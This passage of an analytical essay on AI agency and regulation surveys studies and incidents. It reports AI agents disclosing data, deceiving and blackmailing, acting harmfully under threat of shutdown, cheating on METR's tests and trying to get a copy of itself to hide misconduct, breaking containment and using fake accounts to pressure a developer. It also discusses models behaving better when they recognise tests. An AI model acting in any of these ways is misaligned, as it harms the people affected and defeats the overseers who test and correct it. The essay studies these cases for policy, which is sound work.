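Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *The Shadow Self* by generating scenarios in bulk. The smaller of their two collections contains 1,396 scenarios. In one example, a hospital has more patients than it can handle. An AI system that summarises medical records is falling behind, and the staff want the next summary quickly. The system could keep working through the records or send them to an outside service that would process them faster but breach the patients' privacy.

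Nobody in these scenarios asks for anything harmful, and each scenario has at least one acceptable option. Chen and colleagues ran 21 models as agents, with up to ten tool calls each, and had GPT-4o judge whether they took the harmful option. People who checked 60 of the runs agreed with GPT-4o 95% of the time.

On average, the agents took the harmful option 20.9% of the time. The rates ranged from 10.7% for Claude 4.5 to 25.6% for a very small Qwen model, and depended far more on the kind of harm:

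| Harmful action | How often agents took it |
|---|---|
| Disclosing sensitive data | 41.5% |
| Deception | 37.0% |
| Blackmail | 0.3% |

The blackmail rate is far below the rates in the fictional company. The two studies used different models and situations, so this isn't a direct replication, but the difference suggests that the earlier scenario was unusually likely to produce blackmail. The high rates for deception and disclosure are more troubling because they came from everyday situations.

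Chen and colleagues call this behaviour "intrinsic value misalignment" and attribute it to the agent's internal preferences, values or hidden objectives. They reach that conclusion by elimination. They classify harmful behaviour as misuse if someone gave the agent malicious input or tampered with it, as malfunction if the agent wasn't working reliably, and as misalignment otherwise. But that last category would also include poor judgment. An agent that sends medical records to the wrong place because of time pressure needn't have a hidden objective.

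Agents acted harmfully 26.0% of the time in scenarios about saving effort and 15.8% of the time in scenarios about resisting shutdown. Chen and colleagues wrote these motives into the scenarios rather than detecting them inside the models, so the second figure doesn't establish that the agents wanted to survive. It shows only how often they acted harmfully when a scenario involved a threat of shutdown or restriction.

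Chen and colleagues read 20 of the harmful runs closely and found that in 16 the agent had recognised the competing values but put efficiency or convenience first. In two it misjudged what it was allowed to do, and in the other two it kept choosing a risky tool that the task didn't call for. In most of these runs, the agent pursued an assigned goal too single-mindedly. Only the last two look like tendencies unconnected to the task, and they could easily be errors.

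Further tests on GPT-4.1 also suggest that it was not pursuing a fixed goal. The rate of harmful actions was 25.75% when instructions described the agent as risk-tolerant, compared with 17% when they described it as risk-averse. Asking the model to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour removed harmful actions from about 8% of the scenarios but introduced them in another 5%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but a model with a strong goal of its own should behave more consistently.

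The results are more informative about self-governance. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 whether the harmful actions were ethical, it said that only 3.25% of them were, but it took the harmful option in 20% of the same scenarios when acting as an agent. People also do things they disapprove of, such as speeding when they are late. In four of the 20 runs in which agents considered a harmful action without carrying it out, the agent reviewed its earlier steps and decided that the action was unnecessary or should be reversed. These agents corrected their own conduct, though the standard they applied probably came from safety training.

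### Cheating on tests

Agents can also break a task's rules without a dramatic story to prompt them. METR (2026) found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run in its standard agent software. It cheated so often that its time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

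| How METR counts the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It notes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often models cheat, so some cases may result from unclear rules.

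Cheating is still the best candidate for goal independence among these cases. Reinforcement learning can leave a model pursuing high scores in ways that neither the developer nor the user wanted. Unlike blackmail, cheating occurred across a variety of ordinary software tasks, so a dramatic scenario can't explain it.

But the model may also have no goal beyond finishing its assigned task and simply be careless about the rules. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could adapt the test suggested for the island agents' patterns by offering the model a high score unrelated to its task and seeing whether it gave up some of its assigned work to get it.

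METR also reports that in some incidents OpenAI shared from its internal use, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. This is more than carelessness, since the model must have represented the conduct as something worth hiding. But a wish to avoid being caught often serves another purpose, such as completing the task, and doesn't show what that purpose is.

### Incidents in real use

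In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how an agent deleted much of her email. She was using OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent, and had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the conversation to fit the model's context window, and in doing so it lost the instruction to wait. The agent kept deleting while she sent it messages from her phone, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

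The agent had been assigned to delete old email, and it seemed defiant because the condition attached to that task had disappeared from its working memory. This was an error in the harness. The case is also a warning against judging an agent's goals by how alarming its behaviour looks to the person trying to stop it.

Another incident that month is harder to classify. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected a contribution from an AI agent because the project wanted a human to approve and understand such changes. The agent then published a blog post attacking him personally and accusing him of prejudice. Its anonymous operator later said he hadn't told it to write the post, but he had given it a personality file that encouraged it to have strong opinions and not to back down.

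Nobody explicitly told the agent to attack, so it had considerable operational independence. But the attack was also consistent with its personality file. An operator who tells an agent to be combative and then leaves it alone has supplied much of the motive, even if the target is a surprise. The case would be stronger evidence of goal independence if the same model had retaliated without the personality file.

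Larger incidents followed in the summer. *Media Monitor* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, mentions groups of agents from leading companies that broke containment and disrupted the public internet, often without the companies' knowledge. OpenAI published a report on one breach of its research infrastructure. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) dates the breach to 19 July and links it to a set of evaluations called ExploitGym. As the name suggests, these evaluations ask models to exploit security weaknesses. An agent that exploits a weakness outside the intended target has exceeded its authority, but it may still be doing the kind of thing it was asked to do.

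In an opinion piece for MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), two prominent critics of the AI industry argue that the summer's hacking incidents were really security failures. They think talk of "runaway" models shifts blame from the company to its product. They are right that a company remains responsible for its safeguards. But poor security doesn't explain why a model exploited it, and an incident can involve both poor security and a model that tends to exceed its instructions.

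### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI treated such tendencies as a reason not to release a model. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, published by Reuters in September 2026, reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

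The decision is in one respect better evidence than a single experiment, because OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model and presumably took the results seriously. But it doesn't show why the model behaved as it did. A model can leave its authorised task because it has a goal of its own, is too eager to finish, or misunderstands where the task ends, and the public reports don't give enough detail to tell which explanation is right. As with the useless key in the grid puzzles, testers would need to check whether the model kept straying towards the same outcome in unrelated tasks.

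## Would independent agency make certification and oversight more pressing?

No experiment has convincingly shown that an AI system has goals of its own, but regulators can still ask what would follow if one did. A common argument concludes that certification and oversight would become more urgent:

1. Ordinary regulation works because people can roughly foresee how a product will behave, and because somebody controls it.
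2. Independent agency weakens both foresight and control.
3. The resulting harm could be serious.
4. When serious harm is harder to foresee and control, checks before release and supervision afterwards become more urgent.
5. Therefore, if AI systems had independent agency, it would be more urgent to certify and oversee them.

The conclusion is conditional, so even someone who thinks that no AI system will ever be an agent can accept it.

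### Who has made the argument

The lawyer Scherer (2016) made an early case for certification in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. He worried that rules which apply only after an accident might fail, because nobody may have foreseen what an autonomous machine would do or been able to stop it. He proposed a new regulator to certify AI systems. The makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability for accidents, while those of uncertified systems would have to pay for any harm, however careful they had been. He used "autonomy" to mean only that a machine acts without direct human instruction, not that it is conscious.

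Chan, Salganik and colleagues wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) when agents built on language models were only beginning to appear. They wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what they build. Three of their signs of agency are also in Dung's scheme: goal-directedness, direct impact and long-term planning. They add a fourth, which is how little a system needs to be told about how to reach a goal. They also warned of "emergent agency", which appears as a side effect of general improvements. If they are right, a regulator can't rely on a developer's account of what it meant to build.

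*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency itself as a source of risk, mainly because some subgoals are useful for almost any goal. An agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so even a harmless task gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, although no operator asked for that. The evidence from present models is mixed, because conflicting instructions seem to explain most of o3's resistance to shutdown.

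*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed support for the first two premises. It examines the rules for online platforms, data protection and finance, where regulators expect a company to predict the risks of its activities, control them and explain any failure. An AI agent makes all of this harder because it chooses its own steps, may choose differently next time, and can give a plausible but false explanation of its decision. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies. For example, a developer may know a model's weaknesses without knowing how a bank will use it, and the bank may be unaware of those weaknesses.

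### Operational independence

The case for certification and oversight already applies to agents that have only operational independence. Reed and colleagues distinguish "goal autonomy", which they think only the human user has, from "solution autonomy", which the user gives to the agent. A user who sets the goal still doesn't know which steps the agent will take, and nobody approves each step.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains how the overseer's job has changed. Someone who oversees a program that produces risk scores has to check whether a score is correct. With a chatbot, the overseer has to judge a long text that may have no single right answer. With an agent, the overseer has to follow many steps, some of which may affect critical systems or private data. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents can work faster than people can watch them, and that an emergency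 stop may be no use against an irreversible action. Summer Yue lost control of her email agent even though it had no goal of its own.

Operational independence supports the case for supervision more clearly than the case for certification, because an operator can give an agent new permissions after it has been certified. But if a person has to approve every step, there is much less reason to use an agent.

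### Goal independence

Goal independence would limit a company's foresight much more. A company planning for misuse can list what its customers might ask for, but that list won't include an unintended goal left over from training. Past behaviour would also be a less reliable guide to future behaviour, because a system with a hidden goal might behave well only until it could no longer be retrained.

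The harm could also be greater because every copy of a model has the same parameters. If one bank employee is dishonest, the others probably aren't, but if a model has an unintended goal, every bank that uses it has the same problem. Reed and colleagues already worry about a similar problem in finance, where agents trained on overlapping data could all adopt the same strategy and cause sudden market movements without intending to collude.

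Goal independence would be a stronger reason for certification and oversight than operational independence, but it is much less certain that any AI system has it. Even the best candidates for goal independence so far, such as models that cheat on tests, may have no goal beyond the assigned task.

### Self-governance

The second premise is weakest for self-governance. A system that held itself to good standards might be easier to predict than one that did whatever its user asked, because it would refuse harmful orders, as a good nurse does. People would still have less control over it, since it could also refuse a good order or resist correction it judged mistaken.

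Societies already license self-governing agents such as doctors, who have goals and consciences of their own. Regulators examine doctors before they practise and can remove them afterwards. A doctor who is tempted to break the rules knows she could lose her licence and income, but nobody knows whether a comparable threat would deter an AI system. A regulator would therefore want to know which standards a self-governing system held and whether it kept to them under pressure. There is little sign of this kind of agency at present, so it gives regulators the least reason to act now.

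### What if agency makes the tests worse?

The fourth premise assumes that the checks work. Suppose that a harm costing *H* has a probability *p* of occurring, and that certification removes a share *r* of this risk at a cost of *C*. Certification is worth paying for if

$$p\times r\times H>C$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose certification costs $20 million and removes 30% of the risk of a $10 billion harm. Certification is then worth its cost if the probability of harm exceeds $20 million divided by $3 billion, or about 0.67%. If agency makes the tests less informative, so that certification removes only 5% of the risk, the threshold rises to $20 million divided by $500 million, or 4%.

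The table shows what happens if agency also makes the harm four times as likely.

| | Probability of harm | Share of risk removed | Expected saving | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System without independent agency | 0.5% | 30% | $15 million | No |
| Independent agency, tests still work | 2% | 30% | $60 million | Yes |
| Independent agency, tests work badly | 2% | 5% | $10 million | No |

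Agency can therefore increase the need for certification while reducing its value. In this example the tests become one-sixth as effective, so the risk would have to rise more than sixfold for certification to be a better investment than it was without agency. If it doesn't rise that much, the money might do more good elsewhere. Continuous monitoring that cost $50 million and removed 40% of the risk would save an expected $80 million at a probability of 2%. But monitoring might also become less effective, since reinforcement learning could reward an agent for evading it.

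A weak certification test could do harm. Under Scherer's proposal, certification limits a company's liability, which gives the company less reason to be careful. That may be acceptable if the test removes 30% of the risk, but probably not if it removes only 5%.

Bengio and colleagues point out that a very severe harm can deserve attention even if it is unlikely. If the harm would be $1 trillion, certification that removes only 5% of the risk would be worth its cost at a probability of 0.04%. They invoke the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown. Their argument has some force, because people who disagree widely about the likelihood could still agree that it exceeds 0.04%. However, the same arithmetic would justify almost any expense if the imagined harm were large enough, so regulators also need evidence that a measure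 reduces the risk.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) expect that tests of sufficiently capable agents with long-term plans would probably fail to reveal dangerous tendencies, which means that *r* would be close to zero. They therefore propose that developers should not be allowed to build such agents. If they are right about the tests, then above some level of ability the original argument supports a ban rather than certification.

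### Aircraft and medicines

Regulators certify aircraft and medicines, which have no agency, so certification seems to depend on how much harm a product can do, not on whether it has agency.

The objection is right that agency isn't necessary for certification, but the argument is only that agency makes certification more urgent. Aircraft and medicines are also easier to assess than AI models. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that people wrote the software in an aircraft's autopilot, so engineers can predict what it will do and trace a failure to specific code. Drug companies can rely on established science to decide which risks to look for and how to run a trial. Tests of AI models are still largely improvised. In one of Hadfield's examples, researchers further trained a model on insecure code, and it then suggested hiring a hitman to deal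 with an unsatisfactory spouse.

This reply has a weakness, because the model in that example was unpredictable whether or not it was an agent. Much of the case for testing AI models comes from how little anyone understands them, and it would apply to a chatbot that only answered questions. Goal independence would add the possibility that a system behaves well because someone is testing it, whereas a medicine works the same way whether or not a regulator is watching the trial.

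### Capability and access

A capable AI system with no goals of its own can do great damage if a criminal gives it instructions. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that agents could carry out malicious tasks at superhuman speed and scale even if they were no better than people at any single task. A system with terrible goals can't do much damage if it is incompetent or has no access to anything important. Regulators might therefore do better to ignore goals and concentrate on what a system can do and what it has access to.

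The best objection to making goal independence central to regulation today is that permissions are easier to inspect than goals. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that for people to lose control of an AI system, it would need both the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability. In February 2026, it judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough for people to lose control of them. Agents can now finish much longer tasks. As abilities grow, safety has to depend more on the system's tendencies or on limits to its access.

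Capability can also be hard to measure. Regulators often use the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for how dangerous it is. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects that much of an agent's reasoning ability comes from computation it does while working. Counting that computation would be difficult, because agents can save results for later, share them and work together. Two agents built on the same model could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, despite having the same training computation.

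### Who gets the blame?

If a company can say that its AI system acted independently, it may escape blame for what the system did. Timaite and Castelle call this "agency washing". Other critics describe AI agency as a myth that hides the people behind the technology.

Companies and governments do try to avoid responsibility by arguing that no human made the decision. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this and held the authority responsible for using the system and acting on its results.

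Chan and colleagues agree that people must remain responsible, but argue that this doesn't require pretending that AI systems have no agency. For example, an employer can be liable for carelessly hiring someone who then hurts a customer, even though the employee is obviously an agent. They also think that people who assume machines can't have agency won't notice when they are handing over their own.

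The law often makes responsibility for a tool or an employee depend on what someone could have foreseen, so a company could argue that nobody was at fault because its agent was unpredictable. But a company that knows its agent is unpredictable can foresee that it will sometimes do something unwanted, even if it can't say what. It can then limit the agent's access or decide not to release it.

Rules based on what a company knew can also reward it for monitoring its systems too little. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence that a company knew about a problem, while a company that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. This is a good reason to make oversight compulsory, whether or not the system has goals of its own.

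### Rules made too early

A regulator that acts early may choose the wrong standard and then be stuck with it. Reed and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act on these grounds. Officials can easily verify that a company followed a required process, but whether it makes anyone safer depends on how well lawmakers predicted the risks. A process that suits credit scoring may not suit the moderation of online posts.

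One approach is to require certain results and leave the methods open. Hadfield gives the example of requiring driverless cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers. Reed and colleagues suggest that an AI system should, for now, perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. This approach works well for common mistakes, which regulators can count, but less well for rare ones that many copies of a system make together. An AI system could make half as many errors as bank staff in a normal year and still cause a disaster if all its copies made the same error on the same afternoon.

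Waiting is similarly dangerous because companies will build products and habits around whatever is legal in the meantime. The objection is therefore a better argument for rules that are easy to change than for no rules. It is strongest against detailed certification standards, because a certificate based on the wrong test could reassure buyers for years.

### Do regulators need to settle the philosophical question first?

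If regulators had to prove that a system was an independent agent before acting, they might never act, because it is hard to say what evidence would satisfy a sceptic such as Keshet. Answering even the more modest question of whether a model has an unintended goal requires experiments that nobody has yet carried out properly, and the first convincing evidence might come from an accident.

Regulators can instead act on what they can observe. Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. The idea is that developers can usually identify and rule out harmful single actions but can't be sure that a sequence of thousands is safe. In the simplest form of the rule, agents may take 100 actions in a row if experience shows that sequences of up to 99 are very low-risk. An inspector could apply this rule by reading a log, without knowing what the agent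 wanted or what state the world was in.

The proposal is attractive because it is easy to check, but the number of actions is a crude measure of danger. An agent might safely read a thousand files and then do enormous damage with one command. Small extensions of the limit can also add up to a large one, since each new limit looks safe only in comparison with the last. The rule would work better alongside limits on particular actions, such as requiring human approval before an agent deletes a database.

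Boddy and Joseph would regulate agency more directly. They propose using probes to measure a model's independence, its persistence and the rigidity of its preferences, and using the same technique to raise or lower each one. Regulators could then cap these at lower levels for sensitive uses such as power grids, and insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. Internal measurements might also be harder for a deceptive system to fake than behaviour. But the proposal has yet to become a working method, and the grid-puzzle experiments showed how hard it is to establish that a model uses the information a probe finds.

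Governments could also collect evidence before deciding on standards. Hadfield suggests a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would confidentially tell the government about each model's size, training data, testing and known risks, but wouldn't have to pass any test. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before buying access to it, much as employers check that someone is allowed to work. The government could then quickly stop most commercial use of a model by suspending its registration. The register would miss tendencies that developers hadn't noticed, but governments could run it without relying on a theory of agency.

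Regulators who act on observable behaviour will sometimes restrict systems that have no goals of their own. This hardly matters for inexpensive measures such as logs, spending limits and a reliable way to stop an agent, because they would also be useful against ordinary errors like the one that deleted Yue's email. A ban on a whole class of agents would do far more harm if it turned out to be unnecessary, so it needs stronger evidence that the systems are dangerous. That evidence would have to be about what the systems are able and inclined to do, and regulators could leave open whether they are agents in the philosophical sense.

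The source of a system's behaviour matters more after something has gone wrong. If an agent deleted a customer's files because its harness lost an instruction, the operator can repair the harness and carry on. If the model has a lasting tendency to delete files that stand in the way of some unintended goal, every product built on it may be unsafe, and a regulator might have to withdraw them all. Investigators would need the agent's logs and access to the model to find out which explanation was right.

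## Can an AI agent be certified as safe?

Nobody can yet certify that a general-purpose AI agent will behave safely in every situation. Narrower certificates are possible, and some would be well worth having, but a buyer might assume that each one covers more than it does.

### Four things an inspector could certify

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent that handles customers' complaints and can issue refunds. An inspector could certify any of the following.

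| What the inspector certifies | What the bank learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's procedures | The company assesses risks, keeps records and has put someone in charge of safety | Whether the agent behaves well |
| The model's test results | How often this version failed a particular set of tests | What it does in situations unlike the tests |
| A particular use | With these tools, the agent handles refunds about as well as trained staff | What it does in another job or after an update |
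| A mathematical property | The software around the model never issues a refund above £200 | Whether a refund of £150 was right |

Procedures are the easiest thing to certify, and auditors already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But the Schwartz Reisman Institute found that early drafts of such standards covered how a company makes decisions without settling whether those decisions should aim for safety, efficiency or profit. The institute wants governments to choose those aims, because standards bodies have no mandate to do so. Until governments choose, a company can follow every required step and still release an agent with a dangerous tendency that none of the steps would reveal.

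Pasfield (2025), in *Powering LLM Regulation through Data*, prefers certifying particular uses, such as mental health coaching. Experts would write realistic requests and the answers a good practitioner would give. The certifying body would publish some of these and hide the rest, so that developers couldn't train a model on the test. Experts would grade the first systems by hand, and software could later take over much of the grading. Certain updates would require a new certificate. Pasfield compares regulating models by their training computation to regulating drugs by examining only their ingredients.

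Models have already passed the American bar exam and medical licensing exam, but Pasfield knew of nobody who wanted to certify them on that basis. This makes sense because a person who passes the bar exam usually has other abilities the exam doesn't test, such as remembering what a client said that morning, but nobody can assume that a model does.

A certificate for a particular use would probably help the bank most. However, Pasfield's method grades single answers, so it suits a chatbot better than an agent. An agent might make the refund at its fortieth step, after reading old emails and changing a customer's record. A useful certificate would have to cover whole tasks and name the model version, the harness and the agent's permissions.

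### What tests can establish

Suppose an agent passes *n* tests without a failure. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which an agent would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If the bank's agent handles a million complaints, that limit allows for up to about 3,000 failures. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests. The bank may accept 3,000 wrong refunds, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable for an agent that could cut off a city's electricity.

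The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the agent will face in use. Tests of an open-ended agent can't be a random sample, because users keep inventing new tasks. Long tasks make representative testing even harder, since an agent with ten options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions.

Developers can also weaken a test by training models to do well on it. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment tests.

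A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. One clear case of an agent sending private records to a stranger shows that it can happen, but a thousand tests without such a case don't completely rule it out.

### When a system recognises the test

Tests are much less likely to reveal harmful behaviour if an agent behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of real tasks. If it behaves the same way in 1,000 tests, testers should see about ten cases, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 23,000. If it instead recognises 95% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers should see an average of 0.5 cases, and the chance of seeing none rises to about 61%.

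An AI agent could behave better in tests than elsewhere even without a hidden goal, though goal independence would make this problem more serious. Training could reward good conduct in situations that look like tests and have little effect elsewhere. The agent would then be like a driver who slows down by habit at speed cameras. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often in runs where it stated that it was being tested, but the experiment couldn't show why.

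In a test described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

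Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognising the evaluation. A certifier would need to know which, because improved training should also help in real use, while good behaviour that depends on recognising a test might disappear after release. The testers had supplied the goal, so the incident is better evidence of a model misusing its operational independence than of goal independence.

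The incident also shows a dilemma for testers. Access to the real internet makes a test more realistic but lets the agent do real damage. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests. A sealed environment protects the public but may be easier for a model to detect as artificial.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside experts can at least check a developer's reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models is unlikely. It claims that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder misalignment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

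Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

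The reason a model is judged safe matters more than the verdict. If it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that finding doesn't apply to a more capable successor. A certificate that recorded only "low risk" would not show this limitation.

Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". For an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had received other materials as well as the unredacted report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but did not change their conclusions.

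Giving reviewers more access doesn't guarantee that the public learns more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reviewers had a high level of access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed, but outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

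None of this was certification, because METR had no agreed standard to apply and no official status, though some bills would create official auditors. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' claims. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and the claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra would rather have investigators produce new evidence and publish as much as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. This seems right, because certification under a standard written before anyone knows which measurements predict harm would mostly show that a company had made the measurements.

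### Are AI models like drugs?

In May 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering government review of new models, and some officials wanted something like the approval process for medicines. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, that this would not work:

1. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so its risks are limited and measurable.
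2. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters and a nearly endless range of inputs, so many of its risks are "unknown unknowns".
3. Even developers with full access to their models can't predict or eliminate failures such as made-up facts.
4. A government therefore can't certify a model as safe, and its certificate would create a false sense of security.

Lyons adds that large companies can afford approval much more easily than new ones. He would rely on companies' own tests and on lawsuits. He points out that Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model without any government order, after its own tests showed that the model could find and exploit security weaknesses.

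The third step undermines Lyons's alternative too. If developers can't predict how their models will fail, their own tests guarantee safety no better than a regulator's. An outside tester also has less reason to want a model to pass. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), published a day before Lyons's article, cites drug trials for this reason, since companies run them under rules that a regulator sets. Hatheway sees the Mythos decision as a warning, because public safety depended on the judgment of a few executives. Lawsuits help with common injuries, but they come after the harm, which is why Scherer originally proposed certification.

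Drugs are also less predictable than Lyons suggests. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because a trial found it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators approve a drug for particular uses when its known benefits outweigh its known risks, not because it is harmless, and they continue to collect reports of side effects. A certificate for the bank's refund agent could work much the same way.

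Another reply, from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, is that standards for safety-critical software have long dealt with unknown unknowns through structured risk assessment. This is less convincing because language models, unlike such software, are not as traceable as an aircraft's autopilot.

Lyons is right that nobody should certify a general-purpose model as simply "safe". His argument is much weaker against a limited certificate that expires. His point about cost applies to both kinds of certificate, though public money could pay for some of the testing. Hatheway proposes a network of independent institutes with their own computing resources, funded by government and philanthropy.

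### What a proof establishes

A proof can cover every case, which tests can't do. Programmers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A ten-byte input has about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible values, and trying all of them at a billion per second would take about 38 million years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with a company called Theorem, in which Claude wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small programs that normally feed fuzzing inputs to these libraries. The proofs establish that each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash,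 a memory error or a failed internal check. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, including some that people had missed for years.

People can trust a proof written by Claude without trusting Claude itself. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects any invalid one, so it doesn't matter if the model sometimes writes nonsense. This greatly reduces the work of formal verification. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, had previously taken 20 person-years.

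The guarantee is strong, but it covers only the test programs, which run one sequence of instructions at a time, and not every program that uses the libraries. It also assumes that the chip, a type called RISC-V, and the Linux operating system behave as their mathematical models describe, so a fault in a real chip could still cause a crash. A program that never crashes can still produce wrong results. For example, an image library could turn every photograph upside down without violating anything Claude proved.

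Claude wrote these proofs, but they aren't about Claude itself, and nobody has a comparable proof about how a large language model will behave. However, engineers could prove that the harness enforces the bank's £200 limit on refunds. That proof would hold whatever goal the model had, so it is one of the few assurances that goal independence would not weaken. The bank would still have to choose the right limit, because an agent that can't issue one refund of £1,000 might issue five of £200.

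### Proving that an agent is safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of assurance from software to its effects on the world. They require three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
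- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In a simple version, the verifier proves that

$$P_W(\text{the system violates } S)\le\varepsilon$$

Here *W* is the world model, *S* is the specification, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of violating *S*. For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, *W* would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, and *S* might require blood sugar to stay above a dangerous level. If ε were 0.001 per year, the proof would show that the risk of a dangerous low was at most one in a thousand patients a year, provided that *W* was accurate.

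A single measurement captures much of the danger from an insulin pump. A specification for the bank's agent is far harder to write. "Don't harm customers" isn't a mathematical statement, and people disagree about whether refusing a doubtful claim is a harm. The bank could instead specify something measurable, such as keeping complaints below a certain number, but the agent could then satisfy the specification by making the complaint form hard to find. Each loophole the bank closes makes the specification longer and harder to check, and the proof covers only what the bank thought to include.

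The world model has a similar problem. The bank's agent would need a model that includes customers, fraudsters and other AI agents, all of whom may change their behaviour in response to the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help to build world models, and that a system could switch to a safe fallback when its observations contradict the model. The fallback would help with slow changes, but the agent might take an irreversible action before it observes a contradiction.

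The approach is therefore promising for machines with a narrow task and well-understood surroundings. For a general agent, most of the difficulty lies in writing the specification and building the world model, so making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove it.

### Measuring and adjusting agency

Boddy and Joseph would certify how much agency a system has. Unlike most academic measures of goal-directedness, theirs uses the model's internal activity instead of its behaviour. They divide agency into three dimensions:

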